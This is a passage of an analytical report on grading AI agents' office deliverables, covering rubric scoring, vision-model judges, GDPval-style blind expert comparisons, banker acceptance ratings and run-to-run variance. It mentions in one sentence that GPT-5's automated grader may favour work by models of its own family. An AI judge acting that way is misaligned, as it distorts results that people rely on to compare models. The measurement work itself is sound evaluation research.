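The earthworm slide scored 0.67, which is consistent with passing two of three critical checks (the box exists and has the right text, but is in the wrong position) and no penalty. If the agent had also failed half of the non-critical checks, the score would have been 0.67 − 0.15 = 0.52. An earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, gives zero if any critical check fails completely, so this slide would have scored the same as an untouched file.

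The formula limits the penalty for non-critical faults to 0.3. An agent that does everything requested but leaves the slide ugly can still score 0.7, which seems generous for something a client will see. The benchmark's success rate is stricter because it counts only perfect scores.

Language models drafted the rubrics, and people had to fix more than 81% of them. Some fixes replaced a file check with a vision check. For a task that asked for a light blue background, the draft tested the colour numerically, which was fragile because many shades count as light blue.

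To validate the rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues had their annotators produce two to four versions of the work for each of 30 tasks, ranging from no progress to perfect, and compared the rubric's scores with the intended levels. The scores ordered the versions well overall, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77. The rubrics put all of the "no progress" versions and 89% of the perfect ones in the right category, but only 44% of the "some progress" versions and 62% of the "significant progress" ones. The scores were therefore least reliable for partial credit, which was the main innovation, although many of the misses were near the boundary at 0.5, such as a deck that scored 0.45 when the annotator expected at least 0.5.

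Vision models also make obvious mistakes. In one task, the agent had to put an emoji next to each type of society on a slide. The vision model mistook a farmer emoji for a king, which it judged wrong for a classless society. The slide scored 0.5, although the annotator considered it perfect.

### Results on PPT-Eval

Most of the agents used PowerPoint's web version by looking at the screen and clicking, but one edited the file with code. The table gives the success rate, then the average score.

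| | All 120 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% / 0.90 | 68% / 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, editing the file in Claude Code | 62% / 0.81 | 30% / 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, using the screen | 45% / 0.57 | 35% / 0.48 |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview, using the screen | 38% / 0.49 | 20% / 0.36 |

These models date from 2025, so the gap between people and agents is probably smaller now. Even people got a perfect score on only four tasks in five. Grading errors may explain part of that shortfall, since 11% of the versions that annotators meant to be perfect had lost points under the rubrics, though before the main test the researchers fixed the problems they found.

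Claude Opus 4.5 did much better overall with code than with the screen. On hard tasks the two success rates were close enough that the difference could be chance, but some features, such as PowerPoint's built-in diagrams and design themes, were difficult to reach with code. The screen-based agents had to stop after 30 steps, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 26 on hard tasks, so the limit may have kept it from succeeding on some of them.

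### Regression checks for slides

File checks can do most of the grading when an agent edits an existing deck. Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) present DeckEdit-Bench in *EditPPT*, with 183 editing tasks on 28 decks made by people. For each slide that the agent should edit, they labelled every object as a target (must change), forbidden (must not change) or acceptable (may change in specified ways).

The third label covers ambiguous requests. For example, an instruction to change the font of all body text doesn't make clear whether footnotes count. The agent may change the footnotes' font or leave it, but fails the task if it changes their size. SpreadsheetBench Verified reworded or removed requests like this because its grader accepted only one answer.

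Fixed rules alone grade 157 of the tasks. A task succeeds only if every target is right and nothing else has changed. This rule includes a regression check and doesn't need a finished reference deck. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 73.8% of the tasks, with a rate of 84% on decks of 11 to 30 slides and 56% on longer ones, where one missed slide is enough to fail.

Kim and colleagues also looked for visual defects that their rules miss. In images of 3,149 slides edited by their agent, they found new defects, such as overlapping text, on 116 (3.7%). In each of two runs, about 135 tasks passed the rules, and six of these (roughly one in 23) contained a slide with a new defect. That error rate is small, but their agent can use only a fixed set of editing tools on a layout that a person has already designed. An agent that designs a deck from scratch has many more chances to make text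 overlap.

### An office exam with 7,118 fixed rules

The best evidence that rules can grade a lot of office work comes from a Chinese computing exam that more than 110 million people have taken. In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 200 of the exam's practical tasks into a benchmark called OfficeEval, with 66 tasks in Word, 65 in Excel and 69 in PowerPoint. The exam's own marking scheme supplies 7,118 criteria, all of which a program can check without an AI judge. One criterion awards 0.8 points out of 100 if a certain phrase in a Word document has the right font. Most checks read the file directly, and some use Microsoft Office.

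Lv and colleagues tested the marking by grading answers that exam candidates had shared online. These averaged 95.5%, and 89 of the 200 got full marks. The answers were informal and some contained mistakes, so the average isn't a proper human baseline, but it shows that good work scores well under the marking rules.

The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, scored 68.8% overall, with 82.2% in Excel, 67.0% in PowerPoint and 57.4% in Word. Its code ran without errors on 99% of tasks, and nearly all the marks it lost were for technical details, such as a wrong style name, colour code or animation setting. Lv and colleagues warn that their method of sorting errors may exaggerate the share of marks lost for technical details.

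Some of these details would matter little to a reader. When a task asked for Word's built-in three-column footer, Claude Opus 4.7 built a footer by hand. The two might look the same when printed, but only the built-in one gets credit. A person can pick it from a menu in two or three clicks, while an agent writing code has to know its internal name in Word.

The rules work because the exam instructions specify fonts, layouts and effects, so the grader only has to check that the agent followed them. A manager who asks for "a short deck for the board" leaves those choices to the agent. A firm could write down its house style, as MBABench-2.0 does for workbooks, and check many of the same properties by rule. But none of OfficeEval's eight skill categories covers whether a document's argument is convincing, and only 2.4% of the criteria concern data and formulas.

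### How well vision models see slides

When rules can't check a quality, the grade depends on how accurately a vision model perceives it. *VLM-SlideEval* (Kang, Bao and Goswami, 2025) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, on slides from 100 public decks.

The models were poor at precise measurement. The best one named the right font only 42% of the time. When models had to give the position of each object, the best average overlap between the model's box and the real one was about 45% of their combined area. A box of the right size would overlap that much if it were shifted sideways by nearly 40% of its width.

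Kang and colleagues then damaged slides in ten steps of increasing severity and asked the models to rate them. For damage to layout and style, ratings on a five-point scale moved in the right direction or stayed the same in roughly nine steps out of ten. This is a weak test, because a model that gave every slide the same rating would score perfectly. For damaged text, GPT-5's five-point ratings never moved in the wrong direction, but their correlation with the actual severity was only about 0.5. Using a 100-point scale raised the correlation to about 0.75.

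Newer vision models probably see better, but a grader has little reason to ask any model for a position or font that it can read from the file. Vision models are better used for faults that are obvious at a glance. *AeSlides* (2026) prompts its model to check for only four such faults (stretched slides, large empty areas, colliding objects and lopsided layouts) and to ignore minor imperfections.

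### Charts

The 24 chart tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* show how detailed the questions to a vision model can be. One task is a "football field" chart, which uses horizontal bars to compare the ranges of values that different methods give for a company. Its rubric has 24 criteria, half about format and half about data. For example, the bar for the discounted cash flow valuation must run from 41.89 to 51.56 and be labeled with those numbers.

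A script that read the chart's data from the file could easily mark a correct chart wrong. A common way to draw such a bar is to stack a visible piece, 9.67 long, on an invisible one that ends at 41.89, so 51.56 doesn't appear among the plotted values. A simple rule against misleading axes could also wrongly reject the chart, because the rubric requires this axis to start at $15. That is fine for a chart of ranges but would be misleading for ordinary columns.

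Finance professionals marked 806 criteria on Claude Opus 4.6's charts. A majority vote of three vision models agreed with the professionals on 94.5% of the criteria. The benchmark's main scores come from one of the three, GLM-4.6V, which agreed on 90.9%. Both figures cover only one agent's charts, and a judge that passed every criterion might have agreed with the professionals on about three quarters of them.

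The scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 gets 62.5% in the main results and 76.2% in a later breakdown. The paper describes the main score as the average share of criteria met, but all eight models' main scores are multiples of 1/24 (62.5% is 15/24). They look more like the share of charts that passed, which would explain the gap. Scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.5 gave Claude Opus 4.6's charts an average of 71.1% and Qwen3.7-plus gave them 62.4%, although the two judges ranked the eight models in nearly the same order.

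Every model did better on format than on data. Claude Opus 4.6 met 82.0% of the format criteria and 72.7% of the data criteria, while the weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, met 64.7% and 31.4%, so a grader that checked only format would miss much of the difference between these two models.

A grader that works from images also depends on the program that draws them. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found that its tools couldn't make a sunburst chart (rings showing how a total divides up), so it wrote the chart's code directly into the file. It confirmed that the file was intact but never displayed the chart. The grading software found no chart to export, and the task failed. It isn't clear whether Excel would have drawn the chart.

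### Two revenue figures in one deck

Slides can each look fine alone but contradict one another. In one pitch deck that an agent made for BankerToolBench, a summary listed the company's revenue for the last twelve months as $189.5 billion. A table on the next slide listed $201.0 billion for 2025, about 6% more. The judge caught this because a banker had written a criterion requiring those two figures to match.

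Finding such conflicts is harder without a prepared criterion. A script can collect every number in a deck and compare those with the same label, but here one label was "LTM" (last twelve months) and the other was "2025A" (actual results for 2025). The two figures should match only if the twelve months end with the company's financial year. Otherwise both could be right, so a script that flagged every such pair would raise many false alarms.

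Language models can use the context, but they make mistakes too. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports a test on prose documents, some of which had one sentence that contradicted the rest. GPT-4o flagged about 79% of the contradictory documents and 30% of the consistent ones. At the same rates, 100 decks, ten of which contained a conflict, would produce about eight correct warnings and 27 false ones. Newer models should do better, but reviewers would soon ignore a tool with a similar ratio of false warnings to correct ones.

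Conflicts between files are a similar problem, and Lau and colleagues name them as one of the main obstacles for agents in banking. One solution would be to require the agent to record the workbook cell behind every number in its deck. A script could then compare each number with its cell, allowing for rounding. This would catch a deck that the agent forgot to update after changing the model, though not a number that is wrong in both places.

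### Whether a deck persuades

Several benchmarks from 2026 have agents turn a long document into a whole deck, but they differ in how much information about the task the grader is given. *PresentBench* (2026) has separate criteria for each task and criticizes an older method, PPTEval (unrelated to PPT-Eval), for asking the same questions about every deck.

Most of these benchmarks grade content separately from appearance. *ReDeck* (2026) has one test for the facts a deck conveys and others for clean rendering, the look of each slide and the deck's organization. *SlideLab* (2026), which covers talks about scientific papers, counts unsupported claims, faulty figures and breaks in the story, such as results that appear before the method. It also measures how many of the paper's key points the deck includes.

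These measures can favor less persuasive decks. A deck that squeezes in every key point gets full marks for coverage, but a speaker with ten minutes might do better with only three points. SlideLab also calculates its overall score by ranking the decks made from the same paper on each measure and averaging the ranks with equal weight, so the best of several bad decks can still score highly.

A deck's argument also depends on the order of its slides. When Kang and colleagues asked models to put shuffled decks back in order, the models did barely better than chance, with a Kendall's tau of 0.12 at most. A person wouldn't get a perfect score either, because many decks have more than one sensible order, but a judge that can't tell a shuffled deck from the original can't grade its argument well.

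*X+Slides* (2026) scores each deck for a specified audience, using source documents such as Airbnb's annual report. This is closer to how offices use slides, since a board and a team of engineers would want different things from the same report. But an AI model standing in for the audience, however well specified, has no budget to approve and no reason to doubt the speaker, so SlideLab also asks people to choose between complete decks without knowing which system made them.

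## Blind comparison by human experts

In a blind comparison, a professional looks at two deliverables for the same request, without knowing who or what made them, and picks the better one. Unlike a rubric, this method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what good work contains. OpenAI chose it for its GDPval benchmark because the tasks were too complex to grade automatically.

### How GDPval works

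*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The resulting 44 occupations include financial analysts, lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on their own work. The published results come from the 220 public tasks, five per occupation.

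Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The drummer's loudspeaker must be at about the ten o'clock position, which a grader can check, but there are many good ways to draw the page.

The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The median is five hours, and the longest public task takes 100 hours. The paper's cost analysis uses an average of 404 minutes for the public tasks, while another table gives 9.5 hours.

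The graders work in the same occupation as the task's author. They see the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, rank the deliverables and explain their choice. Each model attempted every public task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the outputs. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

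### Three ways to count a tie

A grader can also judge two deliverables equally good. Suppose a model wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 50. Its win rate is 30%, and its score is 40% if each tie counts as half a win. Its rate of wins plus ties is 50%, which can be mistaken for equality with the professionals, even though graders preferred the professionals' work in 50 comparisons and the model's in only 30.

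GDPval's main figure is the percentage of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work or rated it equal to the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest in 2025, at 47.6%, so graders preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%. The GDPval paper describes this result as "just over half" of the tasks, but OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) correctly calls it "just under half".

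### Results from 2025

Scores varied widely by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% for PowerPoint files, 46% for PDFs and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. The plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so file type may not explain the whole gap.

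Appearance does seem to have helped Claude, though. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude excelled at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy. OpenAI partly attributed Claude's lead to its pleasing graphics, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries*.

GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave it a longer prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The graders were right to care about the black squares, since a client would have objected to them too.

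Patwardhan and colleagues also used the win rate to estimate how much time a model saves. In their simplest scenario, a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task by hand

For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, the expected time is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes by hand. The model works about 90 times as fast as the professional, but reviewing and redoing its work reduces the overall speedup to 1.12 times. The formula assumes that the review catches every unacceptable deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

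### How often graders agree

Grading each comparison took over an hour on average. At that rate, testing one model takes roughly a year of full-time work, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's. For two verdicts H and A on the same deliverable,

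agreement = 1 − |H − A|

The automated grader's average agreement with experts was 66%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 71%. The gap is small partly because the experts themselves often disagreed, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the grader is a good substitute for them.

These percentages also aren't corrected for chance, which matters most when a model nearly always loses. GPT-4o, for example, had a win rate of 12.5%. If there were no ties, two graders who assigned wins at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875²). Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models and lower for the strong ones, which people most want to compare.

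The automated grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that it may favour work by models from its own family. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, mostly because the grader had no internet access or couldn't run the necessary software. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

A second expert can also reverse the first one's judgment. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of the new ratings, judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and in most of the rest found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

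### Later scores and who gave them

Organizations now publish GDPval scores that mean different things. Epoch AI takes its figures from the public GDPval leaderboard, which uses expert graders. It shows the win rate by default, with wins plus ties as an option.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks with AI judges instead of human experts. Its version, GDPval-AA, compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them matches a professional. Each comparison goes to one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

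The results are Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which includes models from November 2026, with a rating of 1866. Muse Wonder Full follows with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the top three are effectively tied.

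| Version | Graders | Compared with | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 | Experts | A professional's work | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% wins plus ties |
| First GDPval-AA | Gemini 3 Pro | Other models' work | GPT-5.2, 1428 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Three AI judges | Other models' work | Claude Opus 5.5, 1866 |

The figures for the first GDPval-AA come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The difference between 1428 and 1866 doesn't measure progress, because the two versions use different reference points for their Elo scales. The current version sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model released after the first version, at 1600.

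### Votes on whole workbooks

Kundurthy, Na and colleagues (2026), who also led the work on BlueFin, applied blind comparison only to spreadsheets in *SpreadsheetArena*. A user of their website types a request, sees two workbooks from unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Each model writes its whole workbook in a single response, as structured text that describes every sheet and cell, rather than working as an agent.

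The researchers collected 4,357 votes on 16 models. Voters preferred one workbook in 87.5% of comparisons, called a tie in 4.0% and rejected both in 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, winning 83.5% of its comparisons that had a winner.

To find out what voters liked, Kundurthy and colleagues measured 29 features of each workbook, such as the share of cells with a coloured background. They then fitted a model in which the odds of winning depend on both the AI model and the features:

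log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + Σ weight × (feature in A − feature in B)

A positive weight means that workbooks with more of the feature won more often, whichever model made them. Sixteen features had a statistically significant weight. The table lists the largest of these weights, along with three features that had no clear effect.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of cells with text | +1.56 |
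| Share of cells with a background colour | +1.15 |
| Share of cells with numbers | +1.02 |
| Formulas that show an error | −1.34 |
| Tall, narrow layout | −0.81 |
| Lookup functions | No clear effect |
| Conditional formulas | No clear effect |
| Numbers typed into formulas | No clear effect |

Voters penalized visible errors such as `#REF!`. They apparently either didn't notice or didn't mind numbers typed into formulas, which every finance rubric treats as a fault.

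Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell from 1550 to 1333 after the researchers accounted for visible features. It still came first, but its expected win rate against Gemini 3 Pro dropped from about 79% to 59%. These features explain a good part of its lead. Some of that lead is deserved, since clear labels and error-free formulas make a workbook better.

Preferences also seemed to vary by subject. For academic requests, workbooks with more number formatting lost more often, perhaps because researchers want to see the full, unrounded values. But only two of the 29 features were significant for these requests, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% level.

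### What finance experts thought of the winners

In finance, workbooks that followed the profession's colour conventions won more often. To check whether the votes reflected professional standards more generally, Kundurthy and colleagues took 52 finance comparisons with a clear winner. Five people with a background in investment banking or private equity rated the 104 workbooks from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which model had made each one or whether it had won.

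The experts rated the voters' choice higher in 22 comparisons and the loser higher in 17, with 13 ties. Excluding ties, they agreed with the voters 56.4% of the time. Random choices would match the votes at least that often about one time in four, so this sample doesn't establish even a weak link between the votes and expert opinion.

Disagreement between the voters and the experts doesn't show that the voters were wrong. Three experts rated each of 15 workbooks, and their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.27 and 0.51 depending on which quality they were rating. The other 89 workbooks had a single rating each. If experts disagree this much with one another, even a voter with excellent judgement would often disagree with one of them.

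The experts' absolute ratings are more informative than votes, because a vote records only which of two files is better, while a banker rating a file's readiness for a client judges it on its own. The average rating for colour and formatting was 1.95 out of 5, the lowest of the six averages, and no model consistently followed the usual colour conventions. This is compatible with voters preferring conventional colours, because the better coloured of two workbooks can still be badly coloured.

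An AI judge also labelled the faults in every losing workbook. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom lost because it had left something out. In 74% of its losses the workbook had an integrity failure, such as an input that wasn't linked to the results, and in 52% it had a calculation error. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text swaps them.) The judge didn't label the winners, so the number of winning workbooks with the same faults is unknown.

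### What comparison can measure

Comparison suits tasks with no single right answer. If two analysts choose different discount rates and both defend them well, a grader can prefer the better argument or call it a tie, while checking against a reference workbook would mark one of them wrong. Graders can also judge qualities that are hard to put in a rubric, such as whether a memo has the right tone.

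Blind comparison can also test how well models handle vague requests, which graders with a fixed reference can't do fairly. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests because it had trouble working out the missing context.

Another advantage is that the benchmark can stay hard as models improve. A win rate against professionals can't exceed 100%, but researchers can replace the professional's deliverable with a stronger model's. GDPval-AA avoids the limit by comparing models with one another. Without the professional's deliverable, however, the score no longer shows how a model's work compares with a professional's.

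The main practical problem is cost. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a grader's first review of a task costs $86 at median US wages, while BankerToolBench's AI judge marks a deliverable for about 50 cents. Every new model needs new comparisons. A different group of experts might also give different results.

### A sign error that wins

Polish is a bigger problem when it hides a mistake. Suppose two agents value a company whose business is worth $1,500 million, with $300 million of debt and 60 million shares. To get the value per share, they must subtract the debt before dividing by the number of shares.

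Agent A's workbook is correct but plain, with no colours and a few unlabelled rows. It gives (1,500 − 300) / 60 = $20 a share. Agent B's workbook has a summary page, blue inputs, a chart and a neat sensitivity table. But one formula deep in the model adds the debt instead of subtracting it, so the result is (1,500 + 300) / 60 = $30, or 50% too high.

An attentive grader will notice that the two prices differ. But valuations often differ for good reasons. In Lu and colleagues' collection, analysts' share prices for the same company and year always differed by more than 10%. The grader may therefore attribute the gap to judgement and choose B, which is easier to read and looks more careful.

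Using more graders may not help, because they average out differences in taste but can't correct a mistake that most of them miss. If each grader has a 30% chance of finding an error in B and otherwise chooses B, B gets 70% of the votes on average and wins a majority vote of three graders 78% of the time.

A perturbation test would find the error in seconds. If the debt rises by $60 million, the share price should fall by $1, but in B's workbook the price rises from $30 to $31.

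GDPval's graders spend about 109 minutes on a comparison the first time they see a task, but even the inspectors who spent 3.25 hours on each of 50 spreadsheets probably missed faults. Experts do penalize the errors they find. According to Artificial Analysis, invented facts were a main reason for preferring one thorough answer over another in studies by the legal AI company Harvey. Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's benchmark now gives no credit to a deliverable with a serious fabrication.

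Grading presentation and substance separately would also help. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase benchmark, judges compare submissions once on analysis and once on presentation, and a pass-or-fail rubric covers facts and instructions. Agent B would then win on presentation, but a rubric criterion for the share price would catch the wrong answer. The benchmark's judges are AI models, but human experts could grade the same way.

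### Compared with code review

In both code review and blind comparison, an experienced person reads the work and gives an opinion, but a code maintainer decides whether a change is good enough to merge and can reject every version. A grader comparing two bad workbooks has to pick a winner unless the benchmark allows "both are bad".

The maintainer also has an easier job than an expert comparing two new workbooks. Automated tests have usually run already, so the maintainer can concentrate on what the tests don't cover. The software lists the changed lines, and the human fixes in SWE-bench Verified changed only about 17 lines on average. The expert has to check the arithmetic as well as the quality, in files with thousands of cells.

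Maintainers have to keep updating the code they accept, so they have good reason to consider how easy it will be to change, whereas GDPval graders never have to update the workbooks they grade. Maintainers can also send work back with comments, while GDPval allows only one submission.

Blind comparison could follow the same order, with automatic checks first and experts comparing only the deliverables that pass. GDPval's graders already write down the reasons for their choices, so an error one of them finds could become a check on every later deliverable, much as programmers add a test when they fix a bug.

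## What the scores say about usable work

An office considering an agent wants to know how much of the agent's work its staff could use. A benchmark score is little help with this unless it's clear what the score counts. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, was the best of the nine models tested in Lau and colleagues' BankerToolBench. Its results range from 0% to 69%, depending on what is counted.

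| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Bankers would build on the deliverable instead of starting again | 69% |
| Weighted share of criteria met | 58.1% |
| Score of 80 or more in at least one of three attempts | 23% |
| Score of 80 or more on an average attempt | 16% |
| Score of 80 or more in all three attempts | 13% |
| Every critical criterion met | 2% |
| Bankers would send the deliverable unchanged | 0% |

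The top and bottom rows come from a sample that also includes work by Claude Opus 4.6. The other rows are for GPT-5.4 alone.

Benchmarks differ in which of these figures they report. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), BankerToolBench uses the weighted score, while the financial research benchmark Finance Agent v2 gives both partial credit and the share of tasks with every check passed. Partial credit is useful for comparing AI models, but a score of 58.1% doesn't mean an analyst could finish the work in 42% of the usual time. If the central formula in a merger model is wrong, the analyst may have to rebuild most of the model.

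### How bankers' ratings became a pass mark

To find out what a usable score would be, Lau and colleagues had 21 bankers give 172 ratings of deliverables without using the rubrics. The main question was how close each one was to something they would send to their boss. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* gives the breakdown:

| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| Sendable as it is | 0% |
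| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

In 55% of cases, the banker thought that submitting the work unchanged was more than 99% likely to end badly. (The 500 bankers in the headline are everyone who contributed to the benchmark, including people who only answered surveys.)

Lau and colleagues counted the top two ratings as acceptable. They then looked for the rubric score that best separated acceptable work from the rest, using this ratio:

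relative risk = share acceptable at or above the bar / share acceptable below it

The ratio was highest, at 3.35, with the bar set at 80, which is where the 16% pass rate comes from. The bar is meant to represent work that needs only light edits, a much higher standard than the "useful starting points" The Decoder calls these deliverables.

The bar of 80 gives a reasonable estimate of how many deliverables bankers would accept, but not of which ones. Bankers found 13% acceptable overall, and their acceptance rate was 3.35 times as high above the bar as below it. If one in eight of the rated deliverables scored 80 or more, which is about midway between the two models' pass rates, bankers accepted about 34% of those above the bar and 10% of those below it, so about two thirds of the work they accepted would have failed the benchmark.

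The rubric may not be to blame, because bankers were hardly better at predicting one another's judgments. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept a deliverable the first had accepted as one the first had rejected. By the same arithmetic, the second would accept only about 35% of the deliverables the first had accepted.

The ratings may also be too generous. In a separate blind comparison, many bankers admitted that they hadn't checked whether a workbook's key values were formulas or hard-coded. Most of the key values in Claude Opus 4.6's workbooks were hard-coded. Missed checks like these could help explain why 13% of the rated work seemed nearly ready while only 2% of GPT-5.4's deliverables met every critical criterion. False alarms by the AI judge also lower the 2% figure.

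### Scores from newer models

These ratings are for models from late 2025 and early 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger ones since. The Chinese company MiniMax ran BankerToolBench on its own M3 model in mid-2026, and the tracking site LLM Stats lists the result as 76.1%, 18 points above GPT-5.4.

The whole 18-point gain shouldn't be read as progress, because MiniMax ran M3 in Claude Code and used its own M2.7 model as the judge. A more lenient judge would raise every score, so the choice of judge could be the main reason for the gain. The harness probably isn't, since the three harnesses that Lau and colleagues compared gave nearly the same results. The 76.1% is also an average of partial credit, so it doesn't show how many deliverables reached 80, let alone how many a banker would send.

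*Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows*, another study of banking tasks, ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first of eight models, with a 33.8% success rate on tasks that took bankers up to eight hours. In BankerToolBench, the same model met 52.3% of the weighted criteria but met every critical criterion on 1% of tasks.

### When another attempt helps

It may be worth asking an agent to retry a task it failed if the failure was due to bad luck rather than the task being beyond it.

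Whether GPT-5.4 passed an attempt at a BankerToolBench task depended mostly on the task. It passed all three attempts on 13% of tasks and at least one on 23%. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of passing, those figures would be about 0.4% (0.16³) and 41%.

According to the published figures, GPT-5.4 passed 13 of the 100 tasks on all three attempts and failed 77 on all three. It must have passed the other ten only once each, because any more successes would have raised the average above 16%. Few of the tasks it failed on the first attempt therefore passed on a later one.

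The four runs of Shortcut's agent on SpreadsheetBench Verified show the opposite pattern.

| | GPT-5.4 on BankerToolBench | Shortcut's agent on SpreadsheetBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 3 | 4 |
| Average pass rate | 16% | 86% |
| Passed at least once | 23% | 98.2% |
| Expected if attempts were independent | 41% | 99.96% |
| Share of failures on tasks that never passed | 92% | About 12% |

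The last row is the most useful for deciding whether to retry. When Shortcut's agent failed a task, it had usually solved it in another run, whereas GPT-5.4's failures nearly always repeated in all three runs.

One reason is probably the size of the tasks. A forum question may depend on a few cells, so one unlucky choice can fail it. A banking deliverable is marked on about 150 criteria, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out, but missing knowledge loses marks on every attempt. Lau and colleagues found that adding banking conventions and formatting guidance to the requests significantly raised scores. For this kind of work, a better request is likely to help more than a second attempt.

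On the banking tasks, about 80% of GPT-5.4's passing deliverables came from tasks it passed every time, so an agent that does a job well once will probably do it well again. A bank could use this to decide which jobs to hand over to the agent, provided that future jobs resemble the ones it tested.

### How large a gap has to be

On spreadsheet tasks, chance variation between runs is large enough to change the order of a leaderboard. In Sigurðarson's five identical runs on 100 tasks, 12 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Four runs with an older model showed similar variation, with 14 of 100 tasks changing result. Claude Sonnet 5 typically failed 35 to 45 of the 400 tasks in a run of the full benchmark, but only 14 tasks failed in all seven runs.

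Early on, GRID also tried repeating only the tasks that its agent had failed that day. The score rose from about 82% to 85.7%, but the gain disappeared in a complete new run. Repeating only the failures raises the score because tasks that failed by chance can pass on the second try, while tasks that passed by chance aren't retested. The result is a version of pass@2 and shouldn't be compared with another agent's single run.

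Even without any flipping, a benchmark is only a sample of possible tasks, and a different sample might suit one agent better. A simple formula covers both kinds of luck. If two equally good agents each try n tasks once and pass a share p of them on average, the gap between their scores will be smaller than

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

about 95% of the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical pass rate | Gap that chance could explain |
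|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | 400 | 90% | 4 points |
| APEX-Agents 1.1, all jobs | 240 | 75% | 8 points |
| BankerToolBench | 100 | 16% | 10 points |
| APEX-Agents 1.1, investment banking | 80 | 70% | 14 points |

These gaps are somewhat too large, because the formula assumes the agents tried different tasks. When both try the same tasks, a hard one lowers both scores, so some of the luck cancels out. Even so, a lead of one or two points on SpreadsheetBench Verified means very little. Shortcut ran one agent four times, and its scores ranged from 84.8% to 88.4%. In GRID's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 90%, but Opus 4.8 also scored 90% when GRID ran it again.

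On SpreadsheetBench Verified, scores are uncertain mainly because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another, so more runs are the easiest fix. More runs would help much less on BankerToolBench, where most tasks give the same result each time. That benchmark needs more tasks, because two equally good agents could easily get pass rates as far apart as GPT-5.4's 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 10%.

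A small lead in partial credit can be more meaningful. GPT-5.4's weighted score was only two points above GPT-5.2's, but it did better on 70% of the tasks. If the two models were equally good, one of them would almost never do better on 70 out of 100 tasks. So GPT-5.4 is probably better at this work, though not by much.

When the leading models score about the same, cost is a better reason to choose between them than score. The top four models on Vals AI's Excel modelling benchmark in October 2026 scored between 75.2% and 76.7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $6.53 per test and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $15.93.

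### Investment banking at 16% and at 71%

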